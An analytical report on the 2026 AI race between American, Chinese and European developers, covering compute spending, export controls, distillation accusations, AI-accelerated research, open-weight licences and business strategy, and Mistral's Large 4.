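These totals are now out of date because American spending has risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, three times its 2025 budget. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. DeepSeek's latest funding round of roughly $14 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about four months.

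Europe has less compute than China. The European Union is responding with a programme of "AI gigafactories", which the European Commission's 2025 plan describes as centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip had the computing power of two or three H100s, one gigafactory would have 11% to 17% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* still projects that Europe will own only about 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, compared with 15% for China.

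### American export controls

Since October 2022 the US Department of Commerce has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The main test, adopted in 2023, multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to score about 2,400, but gave it fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. Other rules restrict sales of chipmaking machines and of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

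Washington has tightened and loosened these rules several times. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That summer Washington agreed to let sales resume, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposes the change. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is also about one and a half times China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

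Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give this some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power through the cloud.

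### How far Chinese chips fill the gap

Huawei has become China's largest source of new AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It overtook Nvidia partly because official Nvidia sales there had stopped. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

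The 2028 figure comes from multiplying two projected gaps. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei will get from China's domestic supply, and nine times as much computing speed from each gigabyte of it. Huawei would then have 1/(11 × 9), or about 1%, of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%, because its chips would still get less speed from each gigabyte.

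Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much more power such chips use. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as OpenAI's capacity draws. The site has 7% of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

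Software is another obstacle, especially for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports faster progress, with Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* investigates whether this is plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can train a large model, but it is still unclear how many such models China has the resources to train on it, or how many experiments it can run.

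### Whether the controls caused the lag

The smuggling is good evidence that the export controls restrict China's access to compute. Buyers would hardly accept the expense and legal risk of smuggled chips if they could get enough compute otherwise. Epoch AI also cites the controls, along with weak domestic chipmaking, as a reason to doubt that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years.

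A Huawei executive said in 2025 that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions and that China's models rivalled America's. Production figures make the claim about chips hard to believe, but the models were only months behind. The lag has not clearly grown since 2023, even though the restrictions became stricter. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because the overall compute gap has not changed much either.

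Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips and trains its models on them, yet Europe has less compute than China and no developer at the frontier. Access to chips is evidently not enough without the money to buy them in very large numbers. Chinese companies have much smaller revenues than American ones, so they would probably have trailed somewhat even without export controls. But revenue depends partly on having good models and the chips to serve them, so the controls may also be one reason Chinese companies earn less. The controls probably explain part of the present lag, and will explain more of it if American spending keeps growing at this pace and China can't import chips to match.

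### What distillation can explain

In its original form, distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. For each token, the student adjusts itself to reduce

−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over every possible next token x, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The full list of probabilities carries much more information than the single token the teacher finally writes. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, so a rival has to use a cruder method. It sends the model a great many prompts, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to write the rest. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but most people use it.

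Distillation works well on narrow skills. After training on R1's output, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the model being trained can't be too small. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this training.

American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a large scale and against their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have obtained around 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, Moonshot would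 have obtained 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek little more than one billion. The MiniMax and Moonshot totals could have made a real difference to post-training. DeepSeek's total could not have helped much beyond a few specific skills, unless the company also used accounts that Anthropic missed.

DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge from OpenAI. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company said it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected included text OpenAI's models had written. This is plausible, since such text is common online, but outsiders can't check it without the training data. DeepSeek's answer also doesn't address the later accusation about Claude.

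Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, though it calls this guess weak. As evidence, Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so the gain from distillation in that case was at most sixfold. A gain of this size could explain much of the missing factor of five, with copied methods explaining the rest, but it could hardly explain all of a tenfold gap. Text from a stronger model also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so a follower still has to build and pay for that stage. Kimi K3's second place on a fully private set of office tasks is hard to explain by imitation alone.

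Distillation requires access to the model being distilled. If it is the main cause of the catch-up, Chinese developers should take longer to match abilities that first appeared in restricted models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, than those that first appeared in generally available models.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best American models now help build their successors. If they help a great deal, the companies with the best internal models and the most chips to run them should pull ahead, even if the compute gap stays the same.

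The most striking recent data concern pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published in November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of its base models on a sample of its own code. This is another name for pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the sample, and a lower loss is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40%, and the second model gave it 47%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

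In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only "in a smaller part to automation", although it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The break in trend may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this worry and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Broader capability indexes, including the ECI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As a possible explanation for the mismatch, METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

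Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the claim more directly. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. They ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure they call very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that one could argue from public models alone that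 the pace had not changed.

Direct tests have been less impressive. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to shorten the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 1% and 1.5%, while human contributors spend about $2,500 per 1%. Newer models have since replaced both. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses more recent data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of task AI can handle there grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. AI progress has also sped up before without automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

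On this evidence, AI is probably speeding up research at the leading companies, though outsiders cannot yet measure by how much. Whether this widens their lead over China depends on how much Chinese companies gain from similar tools. Chinese researchers have good coding models of their own, but these are weaker than the models Anthropic's staff use, and the researchers have far fewer chips to run them on.

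A widening lead could also be hard to see in the usual figures. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one point a month, and the follower is seven points, or seven months, behind. If AI then doubles the leader's speed but not the follower's, the gap after a year is 19 points, and the follower needs another 19 months to reach the leader's present level. The backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, has grown only from 7 months to 9.5, because the leader gained those 19 points at the doubled speed.

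It would therefore count heavily against the claim if the score gap stayed flat through 2027 without a large rise in China's compute, if OpenAI's loss returned to its earlier slope while its use of AI in research kept growing, or if companies without strong internal models progressed equally fast. Microsoft is an early, ambiguous case. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released earlier in the year. Microsoft is not among the three leading developers, so its result may mean that advances in pretraining spread quickly. But it also has enormous computing capacity and a long partnership with OpenAI, both of which Chinese developers lack.

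## Open and closed release, and who uses Chinese models

A company with the best model can charge a high price for access because customers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. If it published the weights, other companies could soon run the same model and charge little more than the cost of the hardware. Rivals could also copy the model more easily, since the weights would give them its full output probabilities, which make distillation most efficient. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that American developers owe much of their lead to training know-how and carefully chosen data, which they guard as trade secrets.

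A developer some months behind the leader gives up much less by publishing its weights, because the customers who will pay most for the best model have already gone elsewhere. Free weights attract users, as well as outside programmers who improve the model and write tools for it. They also help with trust abroad. Many American companies will run a Chinese model on a server in the United States, though few would send customer records to a server in China. The developer can earn money from hosting, apps or cloud computing instead. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) sums up this strategy as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it". Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers, including a version that writes two to three times as fast.

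The size of the newest models makes this easier. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, so most users rent it from a host. But hosts other than Moonshot have no training costs to recover. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of these business strategies uncertain. State support eases some of the financial pressure. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

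Leading American developers also publish model weights when they have little to lose by it. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 on the ECI and GPT-5 at 150. The decision to publish weights seems to depend more on how a model compares with its competitors than on its developer's nationality.

### From Llama to Chinese models

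Meta earned its income from advertising, so it lost no sales by giving away its Llama models. It offered the first Llama to researchers in February 2023 and allowed commercial use with Llama 2 that July. Falcon 40B, from Abu Dhabi, led Hugging Face's ranking of open models for part of that year, and Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the world's largest and most capable openly available model.

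Meta's lead lasted about five months. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, and IBM's *DeepSeek：审视热潮* describes it as arguably the strongest open model available as of February 2025. DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3, in January 2025. Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not regain the lead. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3-235B. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released a few weeks later, scored five ECI points below that Qwen model, although Epoch AI estimates that the two took almost the same training compute. In September 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named four examples of the most capable open-weight models, all of them Chinese.

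By then Meta had stopped publishing the weights of its flagship model. It released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its own services only. Muse Spark scored 155 on the ECI, within three points of the best OpenAI model on sale and five points above GLM-5.1, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released the day before. Meta therefore closed its flagship when it had a model clearly better than the free alternatives. It published Muse Spark Open under a restrictive licence on 15 October 2026, once it had the stronger Muse Wonder to sell.

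### What the licences allow

A licence matters most to companies that want to host a model for others or build a product on it. The two standard software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow both without payment. Both require users to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires users to mark the files they change and grants them rights to the developer's patents. DeepSeek has used the plain MIT licence for its V4 models since April 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

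Moonshot began with an MIT licence and one extra condition. Commercial products that use Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, must display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot was worried about American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it.

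The July 2026 licence for Kimi K3, like the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro, requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* quotes its definition of a "model as a service" business, which is one that gives outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The rule also applies if an affiliate of the user runs such a business, and it covers any commercial use of the model. The definition excludes finished products that only contain a model and services that only relay requests to another host. Moonshot is evidently targeting cloud companies that would otherwise compete with its own API.

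| Licence | Example | Hosting the model for others | Selling products built on it | Modifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | Free | Free | Free, with changes marked |
| MIT | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Free | Free | Free |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 Thinking | Free; large services show the model's name | Free; large products show the model's name | Free |
| Kimi K3 terms | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Separate agreement above $20 million a year | Free for most; large products show the model's name | Free for most |
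| Llama community licence | Llama 3.1 405B | Free below 700 million monthly users; must show "Built with Llama" | Same as for hosting | Free below the same limit; new model's name must begin with "Llama" |

Community licences such as Meta's can also forbid certain uses or users, and the Llama 4 licence excludes companies based in the European Union. Mistral has released models under both Apache 2.0 and stricter terms of its own.

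The affiliate rule can have odd results. SpaceX, which sells access to its Grok models, bought the maker of the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. Cursor would probably count as a finished product, but its maker would presumably still need Moonshot's agreement to build it on Kimi K3 because SpaceX owns the company.

### Measures of adoption

Nobody has fully measured how much people use Chinese models. The most common substitute is activity on Hugging Face, where outside developers post derivatives, which are modified versions of existing models. Alibaba's Qwen family had over 100,000 derivatives in March 2026, according to Luong. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* later gives 113,000, more than Meta's and Google's models combined. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts Qwen's downloads at over 700 million.

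These figures are good evidence that developers like to work with Qwen, but poor evidence of how heavily people use it. Many derivatives are compressed copies or experiments. An automated system that downloads a model every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve millions of customers adds only one.

Routing services give a more direct measure. OpenRouter, an American company, passes its customers' requests to many models and counts the tokens. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens from American customers went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, which makes Chinese use look smaller than it is. It also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic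 or Google, which makes Chinese use look larger. The second omission is probably larger, given how much more the American companies earn. People who use a router are also presumably more willing than most to shop around for a cheap model.

A share of tokens is also much larger than the matching share of money. A common way to compare prices is to assume three input tokens for every output token:

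blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

In April 2026 this came to $2.18 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $11.25 for GPT-5.5. If 60% of tokens went to a model at the lower price and 40% to one at the higher price, the cheaper model would receive about 22% of the spending.

Other widely quoted shares also need care. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese models rose from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% a year later. Nobody can observe all the world's AI workloads, so this is probably a share of the traffic on one or a few services. The Indian Express gives a range of 30 to 46% for American businesses, but as worded, this is the share of companies' use of Chinese open-weight models that comes from American companies, not the share of American companies' model use that goes to Chinese models.

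Three American companies gave more detailed evidence in their answers to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb had told CNBC in July that its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", in a statement quoted by Enterprise DNA. The two accounts could both be true, because customer support may be a small part of Airbnb's AI work.

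DoorDash, the delivery company, reported using 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. That threshold is low for a company of its size, so the count measures how many Chinese models its staff have found useful but not how heavily they rely on them. Cursor went furthest, training its main coding model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model.

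### The "Two Loops" paper

Luong's paper, published in March 2026, is the fullest argument that wide adoption could matter more than the best benchmark scores. It describes two feedback loops. In the digital loop, free weights and low prices attract users, who build tools and improved versions, which attract more users. In the physical loop, Chinese manufacturers use cheap models in factories, warehouses and robots, and the resulting data helps train better industrial models. American export controls mainly restrict the chips used to train frontier models. A factory can run a trained open model on much less hardware, so Luong concludes that the controls may not stop China from building a lead in industrial AI, even if American models stay ahead on benchmarks.

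The digital loop is probably weaker than this makes it sound. When Airbnb adapts Qwen on American servers, Alibaba does not automatically receive the conversations or the adapted model, whereas a closed developer can see much of how customers use its service. Chinese developers benefit from the derivatives and methods that others publish, but so can anyone else. The average lag that Epoch AI measured between open-weight models and the frontier also grew slightly in early 2026, when a strong loop should have steadily narrowed it. A defender of the paper could fairly reply that Chinese developers, with so little compute, would have fallen much further behind without open release.

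The physical loop is harder to judge because it is mostly a forecast. China has the factories, but their data has to reach the companies that train models, and data from one factory may be of little use in another. The forecast would be much more convincing if Chinese industrial robots began to outperform foreign ones with equally good hardware.

Analysts who commented on the paper were more concerned with its consequences for buyers. One of them, Gogia, quoted on longform.social, recommended that companies keep a "Model Bill of Materials", a continuously updated record of each model's origin, later modifications, training data and hosting location.

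### The House chairmen's report

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into the use of Chinese open-weight models in American companies' products. The chairmen argue that these models are already widespread because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models, and because no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. They attribute much of China's progress to distillation, and argue that Beijing is promoting open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

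The chairmen mainly compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. Composer 2 is an example of how a model's origin can go unnoticed.

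The comparison is weak in other ways. A telecom network needs its supplier for spare parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps running whatever its developer does. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost at once. Replacing Huawei's equipment, by contrast, required years and billions of dollars. Dependence would become stronger later if companies built their products around a Chinese family of models and its developer then raised prices or stopped publishing new versions.

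The chairmen believe this phase has begun, and the new licences support that view. The evidence from prices is mixed. By the same blending formula, the price of Moonshot's flagship model rose from $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 to $6.00 for Kimi K3 in July, then fell to $4.00 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is still 3.3 times the January price, but the newest model uses 3.3 times as many active parameters on each token, so Moonshot may just be passing on the cost of running a larger model.

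The chairmen also conclude in the report that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They base this on an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That gap is within the range of four to seven months that AISI had already published in July. The chairmen should be more worried that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

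#### The proposed bans and the replies

The chairmen's 12 recommendations would ban Chinese-developed models from federal computer systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The proposals would extend an order, made public in October, that keeps DeepSeek out of civilian federal agencies. Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer support under these proposals. The Trump administration has been considering a milder rule that would make companies like Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*.

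The chairmen also want an American alternative. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes their proposed national initiative, which would give developers of open-weight models public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Such access would amount to legal distillation. The leading companies would have to be persuaded or paid to help, since they would be strengthening free competitors to their own products.

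Uren supports that idea and thinks the real danger is that American companies lose the market to cheaper models that are good enough. But he finds the report vague about the security risks. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks them with several overlapping safeguards. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, is more sympathetic to the chairmen. He predicts that companies will ignore security to save money, and says China is counting on this (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

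Opponents of broader restrictions had made their case before the report came out. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* argues that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave the open market to other countries. In July, Nvidia and other companies signed a public letter defending open-weight models. Signatories doubled to 50 within a day and came to include OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic or Amazon, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips.

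Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It has set no date, and its new owner has its own models to promote, so the decision would be weak evidence that political pressure works.

### Whether Chinese developers are closing their best models

Moonshot kept its promise to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing them 12 days after launch, according to the dates in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The delay for Kimi K3 in July was 11 days. Moonshot now seems to normally sell access exclusively for a short period before releasing a model's weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 had been out for 12 days by 5 December without its promised weights, which is too short a wait to suggest that Z.ai will not release them.

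Alibaba is the clearest case of a developer keeping its best models closed. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, and in the spring it sold Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its API. But Hedlin's September list of leading open-weight models included Qwen3.8, so Alibaba has moved back and forth between open and closed release. It also has the most to gain from closed release, because it can sell the models through its own cloud.

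DeepSeek's policy of 3 December sets out when it would withhold a model's weights, using three levels that IT之家 summarises in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. If the new model matches or beats that one but falls short of the world frontier, DeepSeek must first analyse severe risks, reduce them, test the model without its protective filters and give explicit approval. At the frontier, it keeps the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety. Exame adds that DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, so a model that is behind overall could still be too strong in one area to publish.

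The policy does not close any existing model, and DeepSeek's present position would usually allow it to keep publishing after the required tests. If it caught up with the American leaders, it would have both safety and commercial reasons to keep its weights private, because it would have a model it could sell at a high price for the first time. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason was decisive. Beijing could also make the choice for its developers, since it was already considering export restrictions on open weights in July, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

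## Mistral and Falcon

Mistral and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) both published open-weight models in 2023 that ranked among the best anyone could download. Mistral has kept building large general models with a tiny fraction of its American rivals' compute. By one estimate, its newest model was eight to ten and a half months behind theirs when it was released. TII released a model with 180 billion parameters in September 2023, then turned to much smaller ones, several of them for Arabic.

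### Mistral's models from 2023 to 2025

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, within months of its founding and before it had a product, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised it. Mistral AI's list of releases begins that September with Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. In the company's own tests, it beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, a model nearly twice its size.

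Mistral 7B saved memory by limiting each attention layer to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In a language model, attention layers normally let each token draw on all earlier tokens, so the model has to store something about every token it has read. In Mistral 7B, older information could still get through indirectly, because each layer works on the output of the one below, which already contains information from up to 4,096 tokens further back. With 32 layers, the theoretical reach was about 131,000 tokens.

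Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023 and made the mixture-of-experts design popular among open models. Each layer has eight experts, and a router picks two for each token. The model has about 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion its name implies, because the experts share the attention layers. Of these, 13 billion are active for each token. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most tests while using less than a fifth as many parameters per token.

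Mistral then became less open once it had a model good enough to sell, as Meta and Alibaba later did. It released its first flagship, Mistral Large, in February 2024 without publishing the weights. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July, but only for research and other non-commercial use. The programmer Simon Willison noted that this made it less open than Llama 3.1 405B, released the day before (Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*).

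Mistral was still close to the leaders in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* gives the updated Mistral Large 2 a score of 129 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as an OpenAI model released two days later, and ranks it 11th of 93 models at its release. It has since fallen to 171st of 260, and the best model now scores 167. Mistral fell behind as reasoning models became dominant. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, nine months before Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral.

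Mistral AI returned to large open models with Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 under an Apache 2.0 licence. The company's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the model's size as 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. heise online's *Mistral 3* reports that it scored 1,418 in Arena's public voting, against 1,423 for DeepSeek V3.2. On Arena's scale, a five-point difference means people would prefer DeepSeek's answer 50.7% of the time.

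Votes of this kind tend to make Mistral look stronger than it is. In November 2025 the French government published the first ranking from compar:IA, its site for blind comparisons, which placed Mistral Medium 3.1 first and GPT-5 30th. The two runners-up were also light, fast models. LeBigData's *La France dévoile son classement des IA... et c'est du gros bullshit* (2025) points out that nobody knows who votes, though it found no evidence of bias. The voters may well have preferred Mistral's French, which is a real advantage for French users.

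### Money, revenue and data centres

ASML, whose machines print the circuits on advanced chips, led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, which valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later, Samsung led the €3 billion round that valued it at more than €21 billion. The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) lists the Scaleup Europe Fund as another lead investor. The European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

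These sums are large for Europe but small for the AI industry. At September's exchange rate, €3 billion was about $3.5 billion, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one month of that quarter. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Anthropic's valuation was nearly 40 times Mistral's. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told them that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. That figure projects the rate of income at that point over a full year, so Mistral will have earned less than $1 billion in 2026 itself.

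Mistral used to rent its training chips. Its technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, says the company trained its models entirely on the infrastructure of CoreWeave, an American cloud provider (CoreWeave, *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*). Mistral now has its own data centres, and seven banks have lent it $830 million for one near Paris. It has planned for 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and eventually wants a gigawatt of capacity, about a hundred times the power drawn by the chips used to train Large 4.

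Not all of this capacity will go to research. Mistral rents computing power to European companies, and Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on its infrastructure in Europe. The rent helps pay for the data centres, but Mistral can't train its next model on chips that customers are using.

New money also takes a long time to become computing power. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Guillaume Lample, the co-founder who leads the company's research, says Mistral bought the chips for Large 4 with the funding round before ASML's. The chips bought with the ASML round were due only in the weeks after October 2026, more than a year after the money came in. If the same delay applies to the Samsung round, that money will add little to Mistral's research before late 2027.

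### How Mistral built Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, as promised. The model has about a trillion parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts, of which the router selects four for each token, and one further expert processes every token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Published counts of active parameters range from 49 to 52 billion, about 5% of the total. The model reads images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once.

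Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in about two months, Tom's Hardware reports. Journal du Net rounds the number up to 4,000 and puts their power draw at about 10 megawatts. The company has not published the training compute, but these figures allow a rough estimate. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed for 60 days, the total was

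3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a fifth of 10²⁶, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Mistral may therefore not be very far behind in the size of a single training run, but the difference in total capacity is much larger. The 3,800 chips have the speed of about 9,600 H100s, less than 1% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. At the same 40% utilization, Anthropic's chips could have trained Large 4 in about 12 hours. Mistral needed two months, during which it could not use those chips to test ideas for its next model.

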